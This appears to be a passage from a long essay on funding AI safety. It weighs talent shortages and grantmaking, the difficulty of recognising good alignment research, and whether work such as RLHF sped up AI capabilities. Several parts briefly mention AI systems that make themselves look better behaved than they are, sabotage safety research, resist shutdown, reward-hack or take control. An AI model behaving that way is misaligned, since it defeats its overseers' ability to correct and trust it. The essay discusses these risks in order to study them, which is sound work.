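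The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that the money had to sit idle. He was the commenter who named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The total of $50 million is more than Muehlhauser's minimum for a newcomer's first year. Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, to investigate for a month or two and direct millions of dollars to groups that look good and short of money. He argued that Coefficient Giving could use the same method if it works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

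Hazell had told Alexander that the real shortage was of relatively senior people, with perhaps six years of experience. Alexander also thought advertisements should make this clear, because otherwise thousands of clever people would put a lot of effort into applications that had no chance.

Muehlhauser replied that people straight out of university often do well as generalist grantmakers. Four people hired early in their careers had moved large sums and contributed to strategy within eighteen months. But Coefficient Giving can hire only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers. He spoke only in general terms about the five organisations. He wasn't familiar with many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recent choices, and had private information that made him doubt some of the others. He said most of the new staff time on his team would probably go into working out what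 the field lacks and finding founders to supply it, which takes far more time than responding to applications.

This answer narrows the original claim. If established groups already meet Coefficient Giving's standard, they need only someone to check their plans, and faster or simpler checks could get money to them. If they don't meet it, more grantmakers will help mainly by creating better projects. So the value of the next grantmaker depends on the performance of the new organisations grantmakers help create, as another commenter argued. Muehlhauser reported strong success, but Hazell wrote that many of the most impressive examples were too sensitive to publish, so outsiders have to rely largely on the judgement of the people doing the hiring.

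Another commenter tested the claim by extending McAleese's headcount to about 1,400 workers and dividing by 50 grantmakers, which gave 28 workers each. If a typical organisation has ten staff, that is about three organisations per grantmaker, and many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments that need no grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, speaking personally, replied that the better comparison is with the people who could be working on AI safety if someone funded them. The commenter was unconvinced, because that group could include almost anyone. Judging by the ratio, renewing grants probably wouldn't be enough to keep fifty people busy. But the ratio is a poor guide to the work of starting new organisations, which have no staff when the grantmaker begins.

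### Fifteen hundred applications

Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for its hiring round because it had too few applications. A rejected applicant later posted an email in which Coefficient Giving reported receiving more than 1,500. Some commenters concluded that there was no shortage, and that organisations reject capable people to seem selective.

A large number of applications doesn't show that many applicants could do the job. Hazell gave reasons for caution that apply especially to grantmaking. A research organisation can review a new researcher's work before publishing it, but a busy manager will find it harder to check a grantmaker's judgement, and a mistake can do much more harm. Muehlhauser added that Coefficient Giving doesn't hire below a high standard, partly because managers' time is scarce.

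The critics still have a good argument. Muehlhauser himself estimates that an unfilled grantmaking job leaves millions of dollars unspent for a year, so a grantmaker who is merely good should be worth a fair amount of a manager's time. Hazell conceded that Coefficient Giving had probably hired too slowly. Growth is also possible. In the year before Zurek wrote, Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from four grantmakers to ten, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. Comparing grants made by people just above the hiring standard with grants made by people well above it would help to show whether the standard is too high, but nobody has published such a comparison.

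One proposal would reduce the need for people who can do everything. According to *What's wrong with grantmaking*, an applicant now has to identify a gap in the field, design a project to fill it and be the right person to run it, and the grantmaker has to judge all of this at once. Different people could do each part instead. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, already pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, even if the writer doesn't intend to carry it out, and then helps find someone who will. A grantmaker could then concentrate on whether a particular person can run a particular plan. Part-time specialists could do some of the work that now needs a rare generalist, though someone would still have to decide which plans were good.

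### When money was the limit

Three years earlier, many people in the field would have said that money was scarce. In July 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. For years, he said, grantmakers had told him that they lacked projects and people to fund, not money, but within about a month that had reversed. He had heard that a recent funding round, Lightspeed Grants, had received far more promising applications than it could pay for. The Long-Term Future Fund, which was paying for his own work, was also short of money. Wentworth relied mostly on word of mouth, but someone speaking for the fund confirmed that it could use more money.

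One commenter blamed the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had given charitable money freely to new projects. The money, and the promise of more, had drawn people into the field. When FTX failed, grants it had promised never arrived, but the people it had attracted kept applying elsewhere.

Even then, whether people or money was scarce varied across the field. Staff of Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, reportedly told one commenter that they had too few qualified grantmakers. Another replied that Open Philanthropy had raised its standard for grants after the collapse because less money was available, as a funder does when money is the limit. A third compared the 135 AI safety grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2022, averaging $38,000, with Open Philanthropy's 53, averaging about $1.3 million. A small grant can take as much work to assess as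 a large one, so a funder with plenty of money and few staff will tend to favour large organisations. Independent researchers could therefore be short of money while the largest funder was short of staff. In 2024 yams and colleagues still found that organisations with fewer than ten staff generally lacked funds.

The 2023 funding shortage may also have worsened the present shortage of experienced people. Wentworth observed that grants for training juniors and recruiting newcomers made much less sense while money was tight. Someone who missed out on training in 2023 could have had three years of experience by now. Nobody has measured how many such people there were, and some programmes kept growing. Still, it is risky to fund the field according to whatever is scarcest at the moment, because the shortage may have changed by the time people are trained.

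### What money can buy, and how soon

Higher pay works fastest because an offer can bring in an experienced person within months. BlueDot's employers were small organisations that couldn't match the salaries of large technology companies, so bigger grants could help them compete. But the field gains little when someone moves from one safety team to another, as with Resolution's hiring.

Managers may be the easiest experienced people to recruit from outside the field. Several leaders told 80,000 Hours that for jobs other than technical research, a talented person or someone with one to three years of relevant experience may need only a course or fellowship to learn enough about AI. BlueDot's introductory course takes 30 hours. A good manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, and can take over project planning and hiring so that senior researchers have more time for the supervision only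 they can do.

Senior managers are harder to recruit. 80,000 Hours describes a circular problem in which employers want proof of good judgement about AI safety, but there are few ways to gain or show it outside the field. Zurek found that organisations often have to choose between juniors who share their aims and experienced people who don't. Many promote their own juniors instead. Employers may cause some of the difficulty themselves. One commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* complained that people without recruitment expertise often do the hiring and favour candidates they already know because they fear mistakes. More money could help here by paying for professional recruiters.

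In 2024, yams and colleagues estimated that a capable Iterator from another field could need six months or more of extra study, and that most people need years before they contribute much. A ten-week fellowship can't replace those years, so MATS looks for applicants who are already 90% of the way there. MATS (2026) offered each fellow in its autumn 2026 programme $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, or about $30,000 over ten weeks, before housing, meals and travel. For 100 fellows, that would be $3 million, about 0.3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. Funders can easily afford ten times as many fellows, but there aren't enough good mentors to supervise them.

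Connectors probably take the longest to develop. They seem to learn by arguing about their ideas for years with other researchers, most of whom are busy, and nobody can reliably identify future connectors. A funder who supports them may see few results during those years and can't be sure of any at the end.

The remaining option is to search for people who already have the experience. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind looks for founders of ambitious AI safety projects, especially among the staff of AI companies. Muehlhauser thinks that grantmakers can find more founders by spending more time searching, and much of his own success has been with people outside Coefficient Giving's immediate networks. A search can produce a leader far sooner than a fellowship can, but it needs capable people to run it. Coefficient Giving advertised for such recruiters in *Help us find founders for new AI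 safety projects*. It offered $5,000 for a successful referral and expected the main difficulty to be a lack of qualified applicants.

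## The case that neither helps until good work can be recognised

Mentors, grantmakers and recruiters have to tell good alignment work from bad. Some people who have spent many years on the problem think hardly anyone can. If they are right, even experienced staff would be little help, because their experience would not have taught them which of their results mattered.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect very capable AI to kill everyone. He wrote that the field was making no real progress and had no way to recognise progress if it happened. He thought a billion dollars would produce "mostly noise". Coefficient Giving now expects to commit more than that in a single year, though not all of it to alignment.

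### Five million dollars apiece

Yudkowsky imagined a funder paying $5 million each to people who had proved their genius in other fields. He expected little good alignment work from them, based on premises about people, feedback and time.

He holds that the ability researchers need is rare and that prizes don't reveal it. It consists largely of noticing fatal difficulties before anyone else points them out, and he admitted that he didn't know how to teach it. People who chose a field where brilliance is easy to see may also do their best work only there. He conceded that very able people who are truly interested and have done the reading, especially those in their twenties, are more likely to contribute than someone picked at random.

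On Yudkowsky's premises about feedback, a funder couldn't hire many such people and keep the best. Unlike a mathematician checking a proof, an alignment researcher may not find out that an idea has failed, because many of the problems will appear only in systems that are already dangerous. A weak model, for example, can't deliberately make itself look better behaved than it is. So neither the recruits nor the funder would know whether the work was good. Yudkowsky wrote that funders would need him to evaluate everything for them, and that he didn't have the physical stamina.

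Most sciences can progress despite slow feedback. Optimistic young researchers try something, fail, and become the sceptical veterans who warn the next generation. Yudkowsky thinks alignment can't work this way, because he expects the first serious failure of a sufficiently capable system to kill everyone. He also expects a deadline, because he thinks five other developers will be able to build such a system about two years after the first. He thinks people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

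The case against funding depends mostly on the difficulty of recognising good work. If talent were rare but easy to recognise, a funder could pay a thousand candidates and keep the few who did well. The number of candidates would be a burden only if nobody could tell who those few were. Early money would also be especially valuable if time were short but good work were easy to recognise.

Yudkowsky weakens the argument by making an exception for himself. If he can tell good work from bad, others might learn to. But outsiders have no results to check his verdicts against, or a grantmaker's. He had slightly more hope for a promise to pay large sums afterwards to anyone whose work turned out to be good. That would delay the judgement until there was more evidence, but someone would still have to make it, and researchers would need salaries in the meantime.

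### Failing many times

Several researchers now think Yudkowsky was wrong about feedback and time. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) quoted Jan Leike, head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, as saying that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, wrote that researchers can fail many times and learn from it. He argued that no single model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models cost so much and progress is so smooth. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, also believes technical alignment research is going better than expected, according to Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* (2026).

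People who share this optimism don't always favour more funding. Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current methods would probably be enough and saw no point in more speculative alignment work.

Researchers also create feedback with "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave, like Anthropic's planned paperclip model. Yudkowsky considered this approach in 2022 and thought it would help only if researchers foresaw all the dangerous problems, reproduced them early, and found cures that still worked in far more capable systems. Model organisms can't show that researchers have foreseen every problem, or that a cure will still work in those systems.

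The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered Yudkowsky's list point by point, thought that a fix meant only to stop a symptom in a weak model had almost no chance of working in a dangerous one, but that someone trying to understand the cause might have some chance. Two teams could therefore report the same fall in bad behaviour when only one had learned anything that would still apply to dangerous models, and a funder has to be able to tell which team that is.

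### Alice and Bob

John Wentworth complained in 2023 that good alignment projects lacked money, but he later doubted that the field was working on the right problems. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. Part of Wentworth's explanation for why the field does this applies even if everyone involved is able and honest.

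Wentworth describes two new researchers with the same training. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even if something has tampered with the evidence its overseers see. She learns why the problem is hard, sees no way to make progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate. He gets small but tangible results, feels he is making progress and carries on, and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth believes Bob has made no progress on anything likely to decide whether alignment succeeds. But Bob's results are easy to see, and their effect on humanity's survival is very hard to measure.

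Extra money makes this filter stronger if newcomers learn from the people who got through it. Suppose 100 people enter the field, half to work on hard problems and half on easy ones. Funders renew the grants of 10% of the first group and 80% of the second, so five people remain on hard problems and 40 on easy ones. Then the budget doubles, and 200 newcomers choose problems in the same proportions as the 45 people who can mentor them. About 22 choose hard problems, and at the same renewal rates two of them keep their funding. The field has grown from 45 people to nearly 190, but only seven work on hard problems, and their share has fallen from 11% to under 4%.

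Even so, the growth added two people to the hard problems. The growth would be useless only if the easy problems were worth almost nothing or the other 180 people got in the way. Wentworth accepts that his model would still hold if the easy problems were the right ones. He thinks they are the wrong ones, but refers readers to other essays for the argument.

One critic, reviewing the essay on LessWrong, the forum where it appeared, wrote that much of what Wentworth condemns is a correct preference for tractable problems. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, one reader sympathised with the drunk searching under the streetlight, who at least has a chance of finding a key that lies in the light. Another objected that no theorem rules out a solution to either Alice's problem or Bob's, so Alice may have stopped at the first obstacle.

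Theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so a persistent researcher may spend years on a question that doesn't matter. One commenter guessed that this had historically been as large a problem as the pursuit of easy results, and recalled that many of the leading agendas of 2018 had since made little progress. Another thought that alignment research became grounded in reality only when people began to experiment on real models, and that the field's worst mistake was starting those experiments so late.

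The strength of the filter also depends on how funders pay. One researcher stopped rushing to publish and took time to learn more deeply, and would have done so sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress. A defender of the MATS fellowship wanted some fellows to get one or two years of unconditional funding instead of six-month grants. With that much time, Alice could find out whether she was really stuck. Such grants would support some people who never produce anything, but a rich funder can afford that. Extra money can therefore weaken the filter if funders use it to wait longer for results. They could also pay people to write up their failures so that other researchers don't repeat them.

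Wentworth also describes a cause that longer grants wouldn't remove. He thinks many newcomers glimpse the real difficulty, see nowhere to start, and switch to something easier within seconds. They justify the switch afterwards, for example by hoping that future AI systems will solve the hard part. One commenter doubted that this happens, arguing that the community rewards people who point out new difficulties. Another said that five years earlier, researchers had openly admitted that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to earn a living.

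### The typical researcher and the war on cancer

Wentworth also argues that the other 180 people would get in the way. In *The Median Researcher Problem*, he claimed that roughly average researchers, not the best ones, decide which ideas spread through a field. If most people in a field understand statistics poorly, badly analysed studies will spread even though the best researchers can see their flaws.

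Wentworth applied this to cancer research in an online discussion of government funding. In his example, a politician declares war on cancer and pays for research without knowing which projects are any good. He pointed out that clinical trials succeed less often for cancer than for other diseases, and found it plausible that a tenfold cut in funding would bring the success rate back to normal and leave the benefits roughly unchanged. He worried more that people doing useless work would come to dominate such a field, set its standards and then decide who gets the grants.

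A low success rate is weak evidence of waste, since cancer may be a harder problem and a rich field can fund treatments that are unlikely to work. If researchers test ten times as many treatments and succeed half as often, they still find five times as many that work. Wentworth agreed that cancer research has made steady progress, because trials eventually show which treatments work. Alignment has no such test, so he expected that if governments spent $100 billion a year on it, more than 90% of the field would be useless projects.

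People in the discussion replied that even a very wasteful system would find more cancer treatments than 300 perfectly coordinated researchers, and that machine learning is a huge field that depends heavily on public money and still advances. Wentworth then conceded that, leaving aside the risk of speeding up AI itself, he was unsure whether a large amount of badly directed money would do good or harm on balance. He was confident only that it would do at most a tenth of the good that simple multiplication suggests. If it did exactly a tenth, $1 billion spent carelessly would still achieve as much as $100 million spent with the usual effectiveness.

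His complaint was mainly about funders who don't understand the field, and he thought existing private funders did much better. Another participant disagreed, saying grantmakers in AI safety mostly rely on superficial signs too. Among publicly funded efforts, Wentworth's fear applies more to LawZero, whose funding ministers justified partly by national sovereignty, than to the Alignment Project, which specialists ran.

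Whether average researchers have this power depends on how easily others can recognise good work. One reply to *The Median Researcher Problem* said that in engineering, better people build better things, and everyone else can see this and copy them. That should also hold for alignment work with a clear measure, such as reducing reward hacking in a particular model, but not for claims about systems that don't exist yet. Other readers thought that the heads of laboratories matter more than average researchers, or that a small minority has most of the influence. One had met a researcher who knew that psychology's foundations were shaky before its failed replications became a scandal, but who saw no way to change how the field worked. If many researchers were in that position, better incentives would have helped more than cleverer people, and funders can change incentives.

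The LessWrong reviewer made a more general objection, borrowed from another commenter, that in many fields most work is poor, often predictably so, and a few people still do good work. Expecting otherwise of alignment, the reviewer argued, holds it to an unusually high standard. Wentworth had said in the cancer discussion that a little bad research does no harm. In his view, it becomes harmful when there is so much that good researchers can't find one another, newcomers learn from the wrong people, and outsiders can't trust a randomly chosen expert. Nobody has measured whether alignment has reached that point. McAleese counts about 600 technical staff, so the field is still small enough for many of its researchers to know one another.

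### Physicists

Yudkowsky and Wentworth disagree about the remedy. Wentworth would recruit people with roughly the intelligence and technical skill of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree. He says that physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see ways to approach them immediately, and that short training can't replace their years of study. He would also keep them largely apart from the existing field so they don't absorb its habits. Yudkowsky's text gives less reason for hope, because success in physics is the kind of visible achievement he distrusts. But he also wrote that in a world likely to survive, half the people entering string theory would have gone into alignment instead and made real progress. He objects more to paying established stars to move now than to recruiting physicists in general.

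Wentworth blamed the present mix of researchers on student clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He said the clubs supply ordinary science undergraduates from ordinary universities. The defender of MATS replied that only about 20% of fellows in the last four or so programmes had been undergraduates, and that about half were working professionals. Personal recommendations, social media and online courses each brought in more applicants than student groups did. These figures correct his account of where people come from, but they don't show how many fellows could make progress on the hardest problems. MATS now also has a theory track, whose strong candidates have come from mathematics, theoretical physics and similar fields.

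Wentworth's main evidence in favour of physicists is that he saw the sort of people who attend ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, making progress on hard problems. One commenter asked whether anyone had checked that physics postdocs get further on these problems, or whether they just spend longer on them without progress. An organiser of the conference was uneasy about how Wentworth used it in his argument and called research on debate vitally important.

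The Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, a nonprofit with eight staff, is a small example of what Wentworth wants. Mike Winer gave up a promising career in physics to join it in 2024. He and his colleagues are looking for a mathematical way to know in advance what an AI system will do. He told visiting mathematicians that the situation was difficult and "we don't have answers", according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian retelling of a New York Times article. As Wentworth would predict, Winer has plainly not turned back to something easier, but it is much harder for an outsider to judge whether he is any closer to a solution.

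### Thirty mathematicians in the Bay Area

Coefficient Giving's $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) is a larger test. Tsimerman, a University of Toronto professor, won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in July 2026. He first planned to work on safety at OpenAI, which a machine learning professor compared to hiring Lionel Messi as a project manager, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. He announced MAISI instead in September. Hemmadi's *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (2026) reported that it will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. The first full research semester begins in January 2027.

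The $10 million grant would cover only two of the $5 million payments Yudkowsky imagined. Split among a single group of 30, it would give each person about $333,000. Still, the plan is close to the one he criticised, because it offers people who have proven their talent in a field with clear standards a chance to work in a field that lacks them.

Tsimerman thinks the lack of standards is a reason to involve mathematicians. They are "extremely comfortable" working on problems whose answers nobody knows, he said in Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (2026). He also argued in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026) that mathematics is critical to understanding a technology's foundations precisely and rigorously. He is a better candidate than Yudkowsky's imagined recruits, because he had worried about AI for years and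 in 2025 co-wrote a paper on ways it could kill nearly everyone. His co-founder, Andrew Critch, comes from a Berkeley centre that studies AI safety, according to Jackson's *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*. The visiting faculty may have thought about the subject much less.

Mathematicians can check one another's proofs, so MAISI will get some feedback. But a correct proof can have no bearing on real AI systems, and its relevance is much harder to check. MAISI also plans to skip academic peer review when speed requires it and publish lecture notes or blog posts instead. This may save months, but it removes one outside opinion. Ordinary mathematical referees might not be good judges of relevance, though.

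Yudkowsky expects a well-funded field to produce plenty of papers, so counting them wouldn't settle the argument. Better evidence against his view would be a negative result, of the kind Irving values, that persuaded an AI company to drop a flawed method. Another example would be a definition of safe behaviour that experimenters adopted because it predicted failures they had missed. Praise from MIRI would also count against his view, because MIRI is so hard to please. His view would gain support if several semesters produced only correct theorems about simplified systems and nobody could say what they implied for a trained network, or if the grant were renewed on the strength of famous names and publications.

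Wentworth would expect people of this calibre to find a way to work on the hard problems, so their success would support his remedy. Repeated failure would count against the remedy but not against his account of Alice and Bob. He could also explain failure away by pointing out that MAISI will teach its visitors the existing theories and work with OpenAI, other AI companies and safety organisations, whereas he wanted such people to form their own community.

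Both sides could limit later excuses by saying now what they expect. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a similar organisation led by researchers from cryptography and other fields, has partly done so. Its measures of progress are precise definitions of safety, results showing what is impossible, mechanisms with useful guarantees, and working demonstrations in real systems. Demonstrations are the hardest to achieve without addressing a real problem. A commenter on Wentworth's essay suggested forecasting how much MIRI would like a piece of research in five years, and funding work with above-average forecasts. That would give funders a number today, but it assumes that MIRI's judgement is right and that there are five years to spare.

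One semester is too short for a fair verdict, and the mathematicians may not have many more before AI overtakes them. Tsimerman told Understanding AI (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, 2026) that he felt quite confident AI would "very shortly" surpass professional mathematicians at what they now do. If he is right, the visitors would be useful mainly for deciding which theorems are worth proving, and Yudkowsky doubts they can do that.

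### Time instead of money

Some people who accept these arguments conclude that extra time would help more than extra funding. MIRI acted on that conclusion after years of research, including a failed attempt to describe an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. It closed its agent foundations programme later that year.

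If people learn to recognise good work only through years of failed attempts, more funding can't replace those years, because some attempts have to come after others. A law or treaty that delayed dangerous systems would give extra years to every research direction, including those no funder would have chosen. But Yudkowsky argued in his 2022 list that restraint by the leading developers would only postpone the deadline unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped worldwide.

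MIRI has had some success getting attention. In Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026), MIRI's president, Nate Soares, recalls that he used to struggle to interest lawmakers. A recent meeting in Washington with one representative grew to about six as others came in with questions. Another member of Congress, Greg Casar, took up the issue after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. However, the surge of interest followed an AI hacking incident and a widely publicised resignation, so it is hard to tell how much MIRI's work contributed.

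Policy work also costs money, so MIRI's choice is partly an argument for spending money differently. A delay would not by itself make anyone better at recognising good research. If Wentworth is right about Alice and Bob, and funders keep renewing grants as they do now, the filter he describes would keep operating throughout a ten-year delay.

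## The case that more alignment research can do harm

MIRI wants more time, but alignment research may leave less of it. A model that reliably does what people ask is a better product. Better products bring in money, and AI companies spend much of it on building more capable models.

Suppose a solution needs ten more years of research at today's pace, and dangerous AI is eight years away. Researchers will have done 80% of the work when it arrives. If new funding makes them 25% faster and changes nothing else, they will finish in eight years, just in time. But if their research also makes AI development 25% faster, dangerous AI will arrive in 6.4 years. Researchers will again have done only 80% of the work, and governments will have had 1.6 fewer years to prepare. If AI development speeds up by only 5%, researchers will have done about 95% of the work. So the value of faster alignment research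 depends on how much it also speeds up AI development, and people who have worked at AI companies disagree about how large this effect has been.

### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, says the plan was to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance capabilities over the past decade that the distinction between the two kinds of research has lost most of its meaning. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

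Paul Christiano began working full time on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017 at OpenAI, which received a grant from Open Philanthropy that year. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) explains his reasons. He wanted to move on to scalable oversight because he expected problems with simple feedback once people could no longer judge a model's actions. Methods such as debate also require a model to learn from a small amount of expensive human judgement. Most machine learning researchers he had talked to thought that was impractical, so he set out to show it could be done.

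The early experiments taught software agents simple behaviours in toy environments. The researchers then turned to language models, which their colleague Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was making much larger. Part of his argument was that safety researchers needed models strong enough to discuss human values with. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed the push for larger models inside the company, while Geoffrey Irving, who also worked there, supported it.

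The feedback work led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The new training seemed to improve the answers more than making the model over 100 times larger did.

By 2021 John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the start, was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, because a model that can look things up might be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined. Another OpenAI researcher, replying to Ngo, recalled telling everyone involved that this was obviously a poor reason. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer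 format and the feedback training, dropped the unreliable browsing, and reportedly reused much of the code.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By one estimate it had 100 million monthly users two months later, and many billions of dollars of investment followed. The order of these projects and who worked on them are matters of fact, but Ngo's account of their motives is partly memory and partly inference. Most of his dispute with Christiano is about how much later a similar product would have appeared without alignment researchers, and any answer to that is a guess.

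### How much difference the feedback made

Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good written conversations. In his view, it succeeded because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He also thinks someone would have developed feedback training once it mattered commercially.

Ngo answered with the InstructGPT result, in which raters preferred a small model trained with human feedback to one about a hundred times larger. This counts against Christiano only if the larger model had also learned from good written examples. Ngo added in brackets that it had, but that isn't in the sentence he quoted from OpenAI. If the larger model was plain GPT-3, we can't tell whether feedback or imitation made the difference, because InstructGPT learned from written examples too. The comparison may also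 overstate the small model's advantage, because that model was trained to please the same kind of raters who judged it. Ngo conceded that correcting for this could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure, but he still found it suspect that Christiano's defence never discussed the result.

Ngo's other example is Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which gave some unhinged answers. He says that Sydney was not trained on feedback and that this shows how much such training contributed to ChatGPT. But the claim about Sydney's training seems to come from outsiders' guesses, and at least one person who discussed it at the time attributed the answers to careless training on examples instead.

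Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, had pressed Christiano on the same point in 2023. Both estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen because he expected the release to set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano guessed that all his own work on feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI only a few days closer.

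Sixteen weeks is about 4% of the eight years in the example above. By Habryka's figure, the feedback research was worth doing if it advanced alignment by more than about 4%, even if it was entirely responsible for ChatGPT. But both men's figures were rough guesses about a single product, made before most of the investment that followed, and neither man quantified the benefit to alignment.

Christiano argued that researchers can learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it, and that debate and similar methods use many of the same parts as feedback training. But he conceded that most of the follow-up work didn't go well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected debate to start giving interesting results on much smaller models, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Alignment researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop feedback training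 and lost little. Ngo is harsher and says the promised next step more or less never came.

### Early progress and sudden jumps

Christiano also argued that some early progress makes later progress less abrupt. If people underestimate AI for years, they will rush to invest once they notice their mistake, and many easy improvements will arrive at once. He would rather have the first systems able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because spending can grow faster from a lower level. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have nearly dangerous systems to study, so he wants that stage to last as long as possible.

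Ngo thinks this reasoning can excuse almost anything. Normally, work done earlier lets people do more later. Early progress slows later progress only if something else limits later progress, and people concerned about safety have found reasons to speed up investment, algorithms and public awareness. The supply of chips was the last plausible limit. Ngo thinks it no longer applies, because companies now spend so much on computing and because many safety researchers expect AI to improve its own software without more chips. He recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that faster algorithms would reduce the danger of a sudden jump. Ngo later learned that Altman also planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would have increased that danger.

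One reader replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument, which concerns the speed of progress at a given level of ability, not the date AI reaches that level. If AI becomes dangerous in 2028 instead of 2032, the world will have fewer chips then, so even progress driven by software should be slower. This is a good reply, but it assumes that early progress doesn't increase the supply of chips. The same reader admitted that impressive products attract money for hardware, which could cancel the effect. It is therefore unknown whether ChatGPT increased or reduced the time researchers will have at the dangerous stage, though it clearly reduced the time they have before it.

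### DeepMind and Anthropic

The defence that someone else would have done the work is weaker if that person was also an alignment researcher. Ngo argues that this was largely the case. He quotes Sebastian Mallaby, who writes in *The Infinity Machine* that Irving's move from OpenAI tipped the balance at DeepMind towards language models. In 2020 Irving and a colleague started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback. The Sparrow paper presented the work as alignment, but Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said that a real chatbot needed this kind of feedback training. Ngo considers Sparrow important for Gemini, Google's main family of models.

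Some people at DeepMind had argued that language models were safer than the agents the company then favoured, which learn by trial and error. Ngo doubts that they were sincere, because alignment researchers at all three companies went on to add trial-and-error learning to their language models. But they may have been sincere, since a language model with some of this training could still be safer than an agent that learned everything that way.

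In its first paper, Anthropic set out to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that the researchers had no such assistant to make safer, so they had to invent one, and that they described this as tackling alignment directly. He credits Anthropic with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT and praises its early interpretability research. He admits he doesn't know which of the researchers sincerely believed they were helping alignment more than capabilities.

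When Irving explained his move to the UK AI Security Institute, he wrote that safety work inside AI companies also speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing that work were correct in many cases, but "uneasy to live in day to day".

Even if every alignment researcher had refused this work, others would probably have done it eventually. One reader argued that Google Brain, Facebook's lab and many academics had no such scruples and would have continued, though more slowly. Ngo doesn't claim to know whether faster AI has been bad for the world. He is more confident that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intended shouldn't have great power, and that their own estimates of the side effects deserve little trust. Another reader objected that if the harm is supposed to discredit the whole approach, its size has to matter.

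### The reply from Anthropic

Sam Marks leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, so he is the kind of researcher Ngo would like to persuade. In a reply to Ngo, he agreed that he would have made the same choices as Christiano and that he should change course if those choices had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced that they had.

Marks thinks alignment progress is bound to make AI easier to sell, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. Evidence that it sped up capabilities therefore has to be weighed against its benefits. He believes that current systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly refrain, and that they could have turned out nearly useless for work that is hard to check, including research on their own safety.

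He hopes developers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. He doesn't promise that this will work, but he argues that if it has any chance, small improvements are valuable, such as making the next model slightly less likely to sabotage safety research. Ngo replied that nobody can measure how close an AI system is to taking control, so the plan could appear to be working until it failed.

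Marks also compared himself to an engineer who improves the aim of weapons to spare civilians, knowing that this makes the army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison and extended it by imagining a movement to prevent war whose leaders built weapons so accurate that they attracted hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Such a movement would be dead, he wrote, because it could no longer tell its sincere members from those who were making excuses or lying. Marks has an obvious interest in defending his own work, but some of his advice goes against his employer's interest. He told people who want to improve the world that speeding up a favoured AI company is very unlikely to be their best option, and recommended organisations such as METR and Redwood Research.

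### Work that companies would pay for anyway

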